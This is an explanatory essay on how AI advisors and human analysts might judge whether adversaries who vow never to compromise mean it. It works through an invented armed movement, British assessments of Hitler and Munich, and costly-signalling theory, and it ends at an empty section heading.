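# How AI Advisors Should Judge Adversaries Who Say They Will Not Compromise

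## What it means for an adversary to rule out compromise

States and armed movements sometimes declare absolutist aims, such as ending a rival state or expelling a people. An aim is absolutist if, taken literally, no settlement acceptable to the other side could satisfy it. A government facing such a declaration has to judge whether the speaker means it, and its choice to bargain, arm or attack depends heavily on the answer. Officials have long relied on human analysts and envoys for that judgment. They can now also consult AI advisors, which are AI systems, usually language models, that give officials assessments or recommendations but do not make the decisions.

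The Upland Front, an invented example, is an armed movement that governs a hill province on the border of Ledria, a richer state in the plain below. A generation ago, Ledria drove the founders' families out of a river valley. The founders then wrote a charter with a sentence that every schoolchild in the province learns, "Ledria shall cease to exist, and its land shall return to the people of the hills." The Front has about 20,000 fighters and some rockets that can reach Ledria's capital. Ledria's government is considering an offer to hand back the valley and open its river port to hill traders if the Front disarms and signs a peace treaty. The prime minister's staff ask an AI advisor whether the Front could ever accept it.

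### Five explanations of the vow

The charter alone does not settle the matter, because people with quite different intentions could have written that sentence and kept it.

The Front may be posturing, declaring an absolutist aim to gain something less. By claiming all of Ledria, its leaders make a demand for the valley look modest. They may also hope to frighten Ledria out of attacking, or to draw recruits away from milder rivals. If the Front is posturing, Ledria should make its offer, bargain hard, and concede little to have the sentence struck out, since the Front never expected to get what it demands. It would help to know which lesser thing the Front wants, because leaders who threaten out of fear of invasion may care more about where Ledria stations its troops than about the port.

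A vow made to gain an advantage can later trap the person who made it. Suppose the Front's present leader would gladly accept the valley, but has spent twenty years telling followers that their children died for the whole of Ledria. A leader who signed after that could be removed, or worse. A generous public offer then does harm, because the leader has to reject it in public. Ledria would do better to talk in secret, to accept a long truce if the leader cannot sign a treaty, and to agree on wording that the leader can present at home as a victory. Ledrian politicians will probably want the Front to amend its charter before talks begin, but that is the one concession this leader cannot make first.

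The obstacle may instead be the members. Their grandparents' graves are in the valley, and for many of them the claim to the land is a sacred value, meaning they refuse to trade it for material gain. If Ledria adds port revenues to the offer, they may see this as a bribe to betray their dead and refuse more angrily than before. The advice in this case is therefore mostly about what kind of thing Ledria offers, rather than how much. An apology for the expulsions might do more to persuade them, and would not require Ledria to give up territory. A formal acknowledgement that the hill people once lived in the plain might also help.

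Now suppose everyone on both sides would be content with the terms. The Front must still give up its rockets, and a later Ledrian government could then take the valley back. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which arises when both sides would accept a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Leaders who expect betrayal have no reason to tell their fighters that the struggle is over, so they hold on to both their vow and their rockets. Ledria should put its effort into guarantees, such as foreign troops in the valley and disarmament in stages, each matched by a Ledrian withdrawal.

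Finally, the Front may mean the sentence literally. An irreconcilable actor would reject every settlement its opponent could accept. If the Front is one, then the valley, the apology and the foreign troops will all fail, although its leaders might still sign something to rest and rearm. Ledria should then rely on defence and deterrence and judge any truce by its effect on the balance of forces. Enemies who will never make peace can still exchange prisoners or hold a temporary ceasefire that suits them both. But Ledria must avoid a peace that works only if the Front has given up its aim.

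More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The Front's treasurer may be posturing while the commander of the rocket units means it, and a leader trapped by old promises may well lead members who consider the land sacred. The better question for an advisor, human or machine, is therefore which explanation fits which people in the movement, and which of those people could stop a deal, rather than whether the Front as a whole means it.

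### What the Front wants, what it will pay and what it can do

An actor can be entirely sincere about an absolutist aim and still settle, because wanting something is different from being willing to make the sacrifices it requires or being able to get it. A few made-up numbers illustrate how the three interact.

Suppose the Front's leaders value the abolition of Ledria at 100, and the return of the valley with Ledria still standing at 30. They give themselves a one in ten chance of winning a war and value the losses from fighting it at 20. War is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to them, while the valley is worth 30. They would accept the valley while still sincerely believing everything in their charter.

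Next, a foreign patron sends weapons, which raises the Front's chance of winning to four in ten. War is now worth 20, still less than the valley. Then more hardline leaders take over, who count the same losses at only 5. War is worth 35 to them, so they reject the offer. The Front's goals have stayed the same, but its means changed first, and then how heavily its leaders weighed losses. An analyst who studied only the charter would have missed both changes. The Front is still not irreconcilable, because Ledria might find a better offer. An irreconcilable Front would prefer to keep fighting, even if it expected to lose, over any peace that Ledria could accept.

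The same arithmetic shows why a better offer may not solve a commitment problem. For the original leaders, war is worth −10. The valley is worth 30 to them if Ledria keeps its word, but a betrayal after they disarm is worth −60. They think there is a 30% chance that Ledria will keep its word, so the deal is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−60) = −33 to them, which is worse than war. To win them over with a better offer alone, Ledria would have to offer something they value at about 107, which is more than they value the abolition of Ledria. If foreign troops cut the damage of a betrayal from 60 to 20, the original deal would be worth −5, and the Front would sign. Someone who had only seen the Front reject repeated improved offers would probably have called it irreconcilable.

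Capability also matters whichever explanation is right. The police can deal with an irreconcilable movement that has two hundred rifles. But a movement with rockets aimed at a capital can start a ruinous war by miscalculation even if it is willing to settle, so Ledria needs air defences against it until they reach a settlement.

### Two ways to be wrong

If Ledria mistakes an irreconcilable actor for a negotiable one, it hands over the valley, the Front fortifies the heights above it, and Ledria starts the next war in a worse defensive position. If it makes the opposite mistake, it fights a war that it could have ended through negotiation, perhaps kills the one leader who would have signed an agreement, and gives the Front's hard-liners evidence for their claim that Ledria understands only force. Threat inflation, which means presenting an adversary as more hostile or capable than the evidence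 supports, pushes a government toward this second mistake.

Trusting an irreconcilable enemy is easier to recognize afterwards as a mistake than refusing to talk to an enemy who would have settled, because the attack that follows is public. A missed agreement leaves almost no trace, and the war itself looks like proof that the enemy was implacable. Officials who learn from remembered disasters will therefore tend to learn more about misplaced trust than about missed agreements, and so may a language model trained on writing about those disasters.

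Since Ledria cannot rule out either mistake, it needs a probability from its advisor more than it needs a verdict. Three terms are necessary for that:

- A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases, before anyone considers the details of this one, for example the share of movements with such charters that later signed a peace.
- A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, so that if nine in ten irreconcilable movements and three in ten negotiable ones wrote such charters, the charter would have a ratio of three.
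- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of the movements to which an advisor gives a 70 percent chance of settling, about seven in ten should settle.

Scholars disagree about how far the Front's words can shift the estimate. Repeating the charter may be cheap talk, a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it is false. One school of thought holds that only costly signals reveal intentions. These are acts or statements whose consequences would deter an actor who did not mean them.

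### Governments that already use language models

The United States has described its use of AI most fully. In December 2025 its Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, opened GenAI.mil, a site where staff can use commercial language models. More than 1.6 million personnel used it in the first six months, according to the department's AI office (CDAO, 2026). The site started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the start of September (Fortune, 2026). The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork, and Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning and policy among its purposes. American diplomats also have a chat tool for research and drafting, which has reached 62,000 State Department employees, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. In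 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, though he did not describe the report's subject (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

The role of language models in actual campaigns is harder to establish. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May 2026 that the Maven Smart System, a platform that brings military data together for commanders, had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley did not say which kinds of AI were involved. Knighton (2026), the head of the British armed forces, was more specific. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, he called Anthropic's Claude "central to the US campaign planning in Iran",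 though he was speaking of another country's operation. The benefit he described was finding and striking targets faster, which is a very different task from judging what Iran's leaders would accept.

Knighton says that a British army programme called Project Asgard uses AI agents and language models to speed up soldiers' decisions in combat, and that troops are developing it in Estonia. He described British military uses of AI as "small scale and to some extent experimental". France's defence staff have had a general AI assistant since early 2025, which answers questions, summarises documents and translates. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices* (2025) presents it as a tool for everyday staff work.

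NATO has its own version of Maven. Janes quotes an April 2025 NATO release that lists large language models among the system's tools for planning and for combining intelligence. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical capability in June and had clearance to run on the alliance's classified network. In an exercise the same year, staff used it to automate the opposing force's responses. Of all these uses, this is the closest to asking a machine how an enemy would behave, though the enemy was fictional and the purpose was training.

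Other projects are still plans, prototypes or proposals:

- In March 2025 the Pentagon contracted for Thunderforge, which is to use language models and simulated wargames to help two American commands plan campaigns, as Defense One (2025) reported.
- Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in 2026, is to scan intelligence continuously and turn it into options for commanders, who keep the decision. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* refers to "AI agents" without specifying language models, and CDAO's *Organization* page gives the first targeting agents a year to arrive.
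- Britain set up a taskforce in June 2026 to bring AI into intelligence processing and military planning, an aim set out in the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Knighton wants teams of AI agents to begin planning work at the headquarters that runs British operations overseas.
- Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, propose AI-generated adversaries for training young officers.

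None of these official descriptions mentions asking a model whether an adversary would settle. The CIA's plans come closest, since Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments, the summary conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Those judgments would include a view of the Upland Front's intentions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, favour using models for strategic planning and regard their adoption as inevitable, but they say that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight. An article in the CIA's journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Planning and policy staff already use these systems daily, so somebody will ask one the Ledrian question whether or not a ministry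 has approved it for that use.

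## The view that declared aims should be believed

The simplest answer to the Ledrian question is that the Upland Front's leaders mean what they wrote, since they know their own aims better than any foreign analyst does. An analyst who thinks they secretly want something smaller needs a reason, and often the only one given is that the stated aim seems mad to people on the plain. Movements can also become more committed to their founding texts over time. The people who join the Front because of its charter, and win promotion by quoting it, will one day run the Front and may hold to the charter more firmly than the founders who drafted it.

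People who argue this way usually have Adolf Hitler in mind. He published his programme in *Mein Kampf* eight years before taking power and then carried out much of it. Within three months of his becoming chancellor, a British ambassador who had read the book closely told London what to expect.

### Rumbold's despatch

Sir Horace Rumbold wrote from Berlin to the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, on 26 April 1933 that the thesis of *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's autobiography and manifesto, was "extremely simple" without the verbiage. The full text of his letter is in *The German Danger* (1936), the British Cabinet's secret collection of embassy reports.

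As Rumbold summarised it, Hitler argues that man is a fighting animal, so a nation that stops fighting is doomed. He holds that a race fights well only if it is pure, so Germany must rid itself of "foreign impurities", and that pacifism is the deadliest sin. He concludes that Germany should gather in all the scattered Germans of Europe, win back its lost provinces by force, and take on its enemies one at a time. It should abandon its old colonial policy and look for land in Russia and the Baltic states. He thinks only England and Italy can be allies, and condemns an alliance with Russia. For the peoples to Germany's east, the aim of taking land was absolutist, since no settlement that left them their land could satisfy it.

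Rumbold had better reasons for taking the programme seriously than that Hitler had written it down. Hitler wrote it in 1925, when he was so far from power that he could safely be candid, and Rumbold supposed that he would now gladly suppress every copy. Hitler had become careful since taking office, so Rumbold trusted the old statements over the new ones. Hitler had also called the programme's main points the granite pillars of his policy, and Rumbold thought that he could no more abandon them than Lenin or Mussolini could abandon theirs. Fourteen years of political struggle had shown how obstinate Hitler was.

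The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Rumbold Dispatch* explains that Rumbold saw *Mein Kampf* as the template for Hitler's actions. That is fair, but he was also checking the book against what the new government was doing. The government had crushed the parties of the left, muzzled the press, imprisoned pacifists and begun its campaign against the Jews. Colonel Hierl, chosen to run the labour corps, had written in 1929 that a policy of resistance to the Allies would mean war in the long run. Rumbold's military attaché was reporting on schemes to give Germans some form of military training from the age of twelve.

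A politician with no prospect of power has little reason to deceive foreign governments, but he also has nothing to lose by exaggerating, and he needs followers. Hitler could have been posturing for recruits in *Mein Kampf*, and the text alone could not rule that out. Rumbold's case for believing the book would have been much weaker if the government in Berlin had been an ordinary conservative one.

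Rumbold also predicted that the government's leaders would repeat their "protestations of peaceful intent" from time to time to lull the outside world, because their plans would take several years to mature and foreign interference in the meantime would ruin them. Hitler was already saying that he wanted ten years of peace. Rumbold took this to mean peace until Germany was so strong that nobody could challenge it without serious preparation.

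If that is right, peaceful speeches are almost worthless as evidence. A peaceful Hitler would make them and so would a Hitler who was playing for time, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The reasoning is sound, but an analyst who has explained away every friendly statement in advance needs some other observation that could change the verdict. Rumbold allowed for this. He was watching rearmament and training, and he did not rule out a "revulsion of feeling" in Germany once the new rulers had taken stock of the world.

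Rumbold also wrote that it was "of course uncertain" how far Hitler would put "his fantastic proposals into operation". Hitler's party had already dropped several clauses of its original twenty-five-point programme as utopian or out of date. Rumbold expected that it would become harder every year to find out what was going on in Germany. So he judged the core of the programme to be fixed and treated the rest as uncertain, though he put no number on either judgment.

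### From Berlin to Munich

Rumbold's successor, Sir Eric Phipps, was less sure. In November 1933 he doubted whether even Hitler knew how far he was still the man who had written *Mein Kampf*. Hitler had not changed his views on the Jews or Austria, but Phipps thought it too simple, and perhaps dangerous, to assume that he still held every view in a ten-year-old book. Phipps also argued that if Britain regarded Hitler solely as the book's author, it would logically have to fight a preventive war. He preferred to bind Hitler with a signed agreement, which Hitler might even honour "by some odd kink in his mental make-up".

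The argument about preventive war is common but bad. Unpleasant consequences do not make a belief less likely to be true. Preventive war also did not follow from the belief, since a government that believed every page of *Mein Kampf* could have armed itself and looked for allies without attacking anyone.

Phipps was still a good observer. In January 1934 he listed Germany's aims as union with Austria, new eastern frontiers, an outlet to the south or east, and some colonial foothold. He guessed that for at least a decade Germany would not deliberately pursue them in a way likely to start a war. His list holds up fairly well, but he was badly wrong about the timing, since Britain and Germany were at war in less than six years.

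Anthony Eden, who had just become foreign secretary, circulated these reports to the Cabinet in January 1936. He accepted the substance of what Rumbold had written in his covering note, which is in the British Cabinet collection. Eden found a "steady and undeviating development" of German policy along lines laid down in advance. He believed that Hitler wanted to destroy the peace settlement and make Germany the dominant power in Europe, and that the only real doubt was the form and direction of the expansion. Believing these aims did not settle the policy for Eden. He concluded that Britain should hurry its rearmament and also consider whether some honourable and safe arrangement with Hitler was still possible, though he warned that this would not be easy.

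The British public knew less. Stone (2008), in *The 'Mein Kampf Ramp'*, says that only a distinct minority treated the book as a guide to Hitler's plans. The English edition of 1933 contained less than half of the text, partly because Hitler's German publisher insisted on further cuts, and much of the missing text was about foreign policy. The publishing historians James and Patience Barnes, whom Stone cites, think that the main ideas, including expansion, survived. Ministers did not depend on the English version, because Rumbold had given them page references to the seventeenth German edition.

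In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to see him at Berchtesgaden. According to the minutes in The National Archives' *Source 2c*, Chamberlain said that he personally had no objection in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from the country. A week later he returned with a plan for the transfer, which the Czechoslovak government had accepted under British and French pressure. Hitler rejected it as too slow and demanded that German troops occupy the area by 1 October.

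Chamberlain told the House of Commons on 28 September that this had been a profound shock, but that he did not think Hitler had deliberately deceived him. He also reported that Hitler had told him privately, "with great earnestness", that this was "the last of his territorial ambitions in Europe" (Hansard, 1938). In a letter the night before, Hitler had promised to respect the result of a plebiscite and to join in guaranteeing what was left of Czechoslovakia once it had satisfied its other minorities. "I believe he means what he says," Chamberlain told the House, citing his personal contact with Hitler. Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of British assessments finds that leaders often rely on such impressions. But that May, according to History Today's *The Munich Conference*, Hitler had informed his generals of his plan to destroy Czechoslovakia by force, and soon.

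Chamberlain also took Hitler at his word, but he relied on a private assurance given to an opponent during a negotiation rather than a programme written for followers. "Believe what leaders say" does not help an analyst when a leader has said two incompatible things. Rumbold's practice is more useful. He gave most weight to what Hitler had told his own side over many years, before Hitler had anything to gain by misleading foreigners.

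Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland was also consistent with both possible aims, only uniting the Germans or dominating eastern Europe. The clear test came in March 1939, when he took Prague, a mostly Czech city.

### Aims, timing and means

*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter 2026) is the best recent statement of the view, and its claim is narrower than "leaders mean what they say". It argues that American analysts should give leaders' public statements more weight, but only when judging their ultimate aims. Consistent statements, it argues, are often a durable guide to those aims but a much poorer guide to what a leader will do next month, or how. A leader who is sincere about a goal may still lie about when they will pursue it.

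*Mein Kampf* was a fairly good guide to what Hitler would do, but not a complete one. He went to war for land in Russia, but he never got his alliance with Britain, and in 1939 he signed a pact with Stalin that, as Stone points out, appears nowhere in the book. Emily Lorimer, a linguist who spent years trying to alert the British public to the book, wrote in 1939 that it foreshadowed everything Hitler had done. But anyone who had used it that summer to rule out a deal between Berlin and Moscow would have been wrong about the most important diplomatic event of the year.

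Bick and Potter accept that intelligence agencies have often noticed threatening statements and argued over them, and that discounting them was often defensible because nationalist rhetoric is noisy and leaders do bluff. But they claim that conditions have changed. More states have one dominant ruler, fewer institutions restrain such rulers, and historical grievances have become more closely tied to policy. Statements that were once mere rhetoric now commit the ruler in front of the public and the elites whose support the ruler needs. This is plausible, though they assert it without measuring it.

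Bick and Potter's main case is the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. At the Munich Security Conference in 2007, he complained of provocations in Russia's neighbourhood and announced a more independent foreign policy. He also reportedly threatened Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, with a Russian occupation of Crimea, the Donbas and much of the south-east if Ukraine concluded an association agreement with the European Union. Bick and Potter date this threat to 2003, which appears to be a mistake, since Yanukovych became president only in 2010 and the agreement was ready to sign in 2013. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 surprised American officials. The next year, Russian forces intervened in Syria. Russian officials had said repeatedly that the survival of Bashar al-Assad's government was essential, but the Americans had expected Moscow to send only money and supplies.

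In the summer of 2021 Putin published a long essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians. It alarmed analysts but did not persuade them that an invasion was imminent. That autumn, American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion, but only after obtaining specific information about Russian plans. Putin lied about his near-term plans. He assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before the 2022 invasion he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back.

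Bick and Potter conclude that American officials relied too heavily on precedent and underestimated how much risk Putin would run. But the events of 2021 also show that Putin's essay was of little use without other evidence. An official who fully believed it would have known that Putin did not regard Ukraine as a separate nation with a future outside Russia's orbit, but not whether he meant to invade in 2022, in 2030 or never. The threat to Yanukovych described what Russia would do if Ukraine signed, so it was evidence of a red line, which a government can bargain over.

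A statement that stays the same for decades cannot explain why something happens in one year and not another. China's leaders have claimed Taiwan since 1949. There is little doubt that they sincerely want unification, but knowing this has barely helped predict what they would do in any particular year. Bick and Potter suggest watching for changes instead, such as a sudden increase in references to past humiliation, which might signal that leaders are more willing to take risks, and even when they will make a major move. This would be a real improvement if it worked, but Bick and Potter do not say how often leaders have talked that way and then done nothing.

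The founding charter of Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, rejected Israel's existence outright. Yet for years before the October 2023 attack, Israeli officers believed that Hamas was deterred, did not want a full-scale war and preferred to keep the calm, according to the Israeli military's own investigation, published in February 2025. Military intelligence had obtained versions of the plan for a mass assault across the border and judged it unrealistic.

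None of those judgments required anyone to think that Hamas had given up its aim, although people often cite the episode as a failure to take Hamas at its word. An officer could believe the charter was entirely sincere and still suppose that the movement's leaders wanted a few quiet years, or could not get thousands of fighters through the fence. The military was wrong about timing and means, the subjects on which public statements are the weakest evidence. The attack plan was much better evidence on both than the charter, but believing the charter should have made officers slower to dismiss the plan. A declared aim cannot show when an attack will come, and is probably most useful to analysts in making them slower to explain away other signs of one.

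### The vows that came to nothing

Hitler, Putin and Hamas are cited as examples because they acted on their declared aims. Leaders who promised to destroy a neighbour but never tried are rarely written about, so the examples can make such declarations seem a better guide to action than they are.

Suppose there are 200 hostile movements, and 100 of them have published a vow to destroy their enemy. Of the movements with a vow, 15 launch an all-out war, as do 5 of those without one. Someone who knows only that a movement has published such a vow should put the chance of all-out war at 15 percent, up from 10 percent for the whole group. The vow is evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but it is much weaker evidence than it would seem to a historian who studies only the 20 wars. That historian will find that 15 of them, or three in four, followed a vow, and may well conclude that governments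 should have listened, but the study leaves out the 85 movements that made the vow and never acted on it.

The real count might be higher or lower. The historical cases in this section cannot establish it because they are not a systematic sample. Bick and Potter add China's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors, which many observers dismissed as aspiration until Chinese firms made advanced chips at home. The example is fair, but they again chose it because the declared aim was followed by results.

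The folder that contains Rumbold's despatch also contains a counterexample, a letter Phipps wrote in October 1933 to a senior official in London. It describes the German Communists, who had won five or six million votes and had a fighting organisation with 250,000 members. Their "bloodthirsty talk about revolution and retribution meant nothing". They put up no resistance when Hitler moved against them, and by Phipps's account more than half of the fighters were now in Hitler's own brownshirts. Respectable Germans had been terrified of the Communists, and Nazi propagandists had exploited that fear. An observer in Berlin in 1932 who applied the rule "believe the absolutists" to both movements would have been right about the Nazis and wrong about the Communists.

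Rumbold avoided part of this trap by looking at more than the vow. Those who copy his conclusion without his method are more likely to exaggerate threats, as Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet aims for the CIA in 1976, is usually accused of doing. But dismissing declared aims can also lead to serious mistakes. In 1942, when the Nazis were already murdering Jews across Europe, Franz Neumann, a German émigré scholar who knew the Nazi state as well as anyone outside it, argued that its leaders used ideologies as mere techniques of domination. Stone quotes him as an example of how even well-informed Germans discounted what Hitler had written.

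### Was Munich a misreading at all?

In politics, "Munich" came to mean a naive prime minister's failure to see what Hitler wanted. Jeffrey Record writes in a monograph for the US Army that no other historical event has had more influence on American decisions to use force since the Second World War. People who argue that declared aims should be believed use Munich as their standard example of what happens to governments that do not believe them.

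Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject that story. They define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, one-sided concessions to avoid war, at least for a while. A government might adopt it to settle grievances for good, to concentrate on a more dangerous enemy, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. They argue that Britain was mainly buying time. Its leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By 1936 they thought the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany, and they expected rearmament to shift it back by the end of the decade.

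Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, summarises a different version by Christopher Layne, in which Chamberlain wanted time in order to avoid the war altogether. If Britain had enough bombers to punish Germany and air defences good enough to survive its first blow, it could make Hitler prefer negotiation.

Some of the record supports the idea of delay. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938) record a meeting on the morning of 19 September, between Chamberlain's two flights. Chamberlain reported that the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, feared that Hitler's real aim was to dominate central and south-eastern Europe, and some of the ministers present had the same thought. Neither the war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, nor Duff Cooper, who ran the navy, sounds deceived about Hitler. Hore-Belisha was afraid that handing over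 the Sudetenland was only "a postponement of the evil day". Cooper replied that the prospect of war was so appalling that postponing the evil day was the right course.

The buying-time account fits Chamberlain less well than it fits several of his ministers, at least in September 1938. The *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* (1938) records a closed meeting on 24 September, where a Cabinet colleague, Malcolm MacDonald, reported that Chamberlain had returned from his second trip "convinced that Herr Hitler's objectives were limited" and hoping that a settlement over Czechoslovakia would lead to a general one in Europe. The record is second-hand, but it is marked most secret, so the confidence he expressed in the Commons four days later was probably more than a show for the public. Three scholars have also replied to the buying-time account in Barros, Imlay and colleagues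 (2009), *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*.

The two accounts can be combined. A minister who could not decide what Hitler wanted might still have favoured giving up the Sudetenland. If Hitler's aims were limited, the concession might satisfy him, and if they were not, Britain would at least have more aircraft when the war came. But the argument for delay works only if Britain was gaining on Germany, and Pischedda shows that it was losing ground.

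| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's share of all great powers' capabilities | 14% (1934) | 24% (1939) |
| Britain's share | 9.5% (1934) | 13% (1939) |
| Britain and France together | 19% (1934) | 18.5% (1939) |
| French divisions for each German division in the west | 5 (1938) | 2.5 (1939) |
| German armoured divisions | 3 (1938) | 6 (1939) |

The shares are crude because they come from an index that combines military, industrial and population figures, but more detailed evidence is consistent with them. Between October 1938 and September 1939, the German air force grew by 179 percent and the British by 91 percent. Germany also took over Czechoslovakia's arms stocks and factories without a fight, and no longer had to face its mountain fortifications. The historian Williamson Murray, on whom Pischedda draws heavily, argues that a war in 1938 would have been hard but would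 have brought down the Nazi regime with considerably smaller losses.

Britain did benefit from the year's delay. It replaced most of its obsolete fighters with Hurricanes and Spitfires and extended its radar, although German fighters improved as well. It may also have gained unity, which an index of divisions and steel output doesn't measure. Chamberlain told the Commons that the country would not have followed him into a war to keep the Sudeten Germans under Czechoslovak rule, and at the meeting on 24 September all the Dominion high commissioners personally favoured accepting Hitler's terms.

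Ministers had most of the military figures. In February 1937 British officials estimated that the German army would add 15 divisions a year, while the French army could hardly grow at all. An air force plan of October 1937 aimed to reach by the summer of 1941 roughly the strength that Germany was expected to have in late 1938. Pischedda attributes this to competition neglect, the tendency to concentrate on one's own improvement and forget that a rival is improving too. When the Cabinet discussed Czechoslovakia on 22 March 1938, one minister, unnamed in the minutes, saw the problem. He granted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" Most of his colleagues sided with Chamberlain.

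If Ripsman and Levy are right, the men who conceded the Sudetenland had read Hitler more or less correctly but miscalculated. If they are wrong about Chamberlain, then he did misjudge Hitler's aims, but because he believed something Hitler had told him. Munich is not a clear case, on either account, of a government failing because it refused to believe a declared aim. It is also risky to infer people's beliefs from a concession they made, since Hore-Belisha and Chamberlain supported the same policy with very different views of Hitler. An advisor who told the Cabinet in March 1938 that Hitler meant what he wrote would have added little to the papers Eden had circulated two years before. The unnamed minister's question was more useful, and Whitehall already had the figures to answer it.

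## The view that only costly actions reveal intentions

Hitler's assurance to Chamberlain about the Sudetenland was cheap talk. Many political scientists conclude that a government should give such statements very little weight, whether friendly or menacing, and look for costly signals instead. The Upland Front's charter is also weak evidence by that standard, unless somebody would punish a leader who removed the sentence.

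### How to make a claim believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will not pay more than $16,000, and will lose $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can now believe the limit because the bet has made it real, and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

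Negotiators can do the same with public opinion. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2, expect an offer of $1.60, and stir up their members until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted much less than $2. Governments make public statements before a conference for the same reason. Schelling saw the danger that both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions and then fail to reach a deal that both wanted. He also warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. Ledria's analysts have this difficulty with a fiery speech by the Front's leader.

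Robert Jervis, a political scientist, examined the problem from the observer's side in a 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, the book separates signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which would take too many resources to fake or are too much a part of what the actor is. A broadcast by the Front is a signal. The share of its budget spent on river-crossing equipment is closer to an index.

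Later writers call both of these signals and distinguish them by cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending something now that cannot be recovered, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war because a leader whose hands are tied cannot easily retreat when the other side stands firm.

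Leaders sometimes bluff at great expense, which Fearon recognised as a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one explanation. Mobilising an army costs money whether or not war follows, but it also improves the chance of winning, which changes the leader's incentive to fight. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Even troops on a border therefore do not prove that their government would use them.

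### A price that a bluffer would not pay

For example, suppose the Front wants Ledria to believe that it would fight rather than give up its claim to the valley. Being believed is worth 4 to the Front if it is bluffing and 10 if it is committed. The Front could try to prove its commitment by keeping a third of its fighters on an exposed ridge all winter.

If the burden of the winter is 3, either kind of Front would bear it, and Ledria learns nothing from the campfires. If it is 12, neither would. Between 4 and 10, only the committed Front would. At 6, for example, the committed Front comes out ahead by 4, while a bluffer would lose 2. Economists call this separation because the two kinds of actor behave differently, so an observer can tell them apart.

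Ledria has to know roughly what those numbers are and who is paying. If a foreign patron covers half the cost of the winter, the Front's share falls from 6 to 3, which a bluffer can afford. The amount the Front spends is also a poor measure of how committed it is. A committed Front needs to spend only a little more than 4 to distinguish itself from a bluffer, so it may well spend no more than that, even though it would have paid 9.

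Separation also shows only how much the Front values the stakes, not whether any settlement would satisfy it, so it reveals less about the charter than it seems to. A Front that wants only the valley and would sign a treaty tomorrow to get it may value being believed at 10, and so may an irreconcilable Front. Both would then spend the winter on the ridge.

Suppose Ledria's analysts begin by giving a 50 percent chance that the Front is bluffing, 40 percent that it is serious but would settle for the valley, and 10 percent that it is irreconcilable. The campfires rule out the bluff, which raises the chance that the Front would settle to 80 percent and the chance that it is irreconcilable to 20 percent. The second chance has doubled, which matters, but the Front is still four times as likely to be willing to settle. Those odds haven't changed because the evidence from the winter is equally likely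 in either case. An advisor who reports that the Front has proved it is serious would be right, but a minister could easily hear this as proof that the Front will never settle.

To tell those two apart, Ledria needs the Front to make a sacrifice whose size depends on its ultimate aim. For example, the Front might give up the rockets that can reach the capital and keep the short-range ones that protect the hills. Suppose serious talks are worth 8 to either kind of Front, and giving up the long-range rockets is a loss of 3 to a Front that wants only the valley and 15 to one that still plans to abolish Ledria. Then only the first would give up those rockets to get talks.

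Ledria would learn much less from a refusal. If the Front wants only the valley but expects Ledria to attack, it needs the long-range rockets to deter that attack, and losing them might leave it worse off by 12. It would refuse for the same reason that armed movements often refuse to disarm at the end of civil wars. The test can therefore give good evidence that an adversary is willing to settle, but only weak evidence that it is not.

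### Whether people read costs as the theory expects

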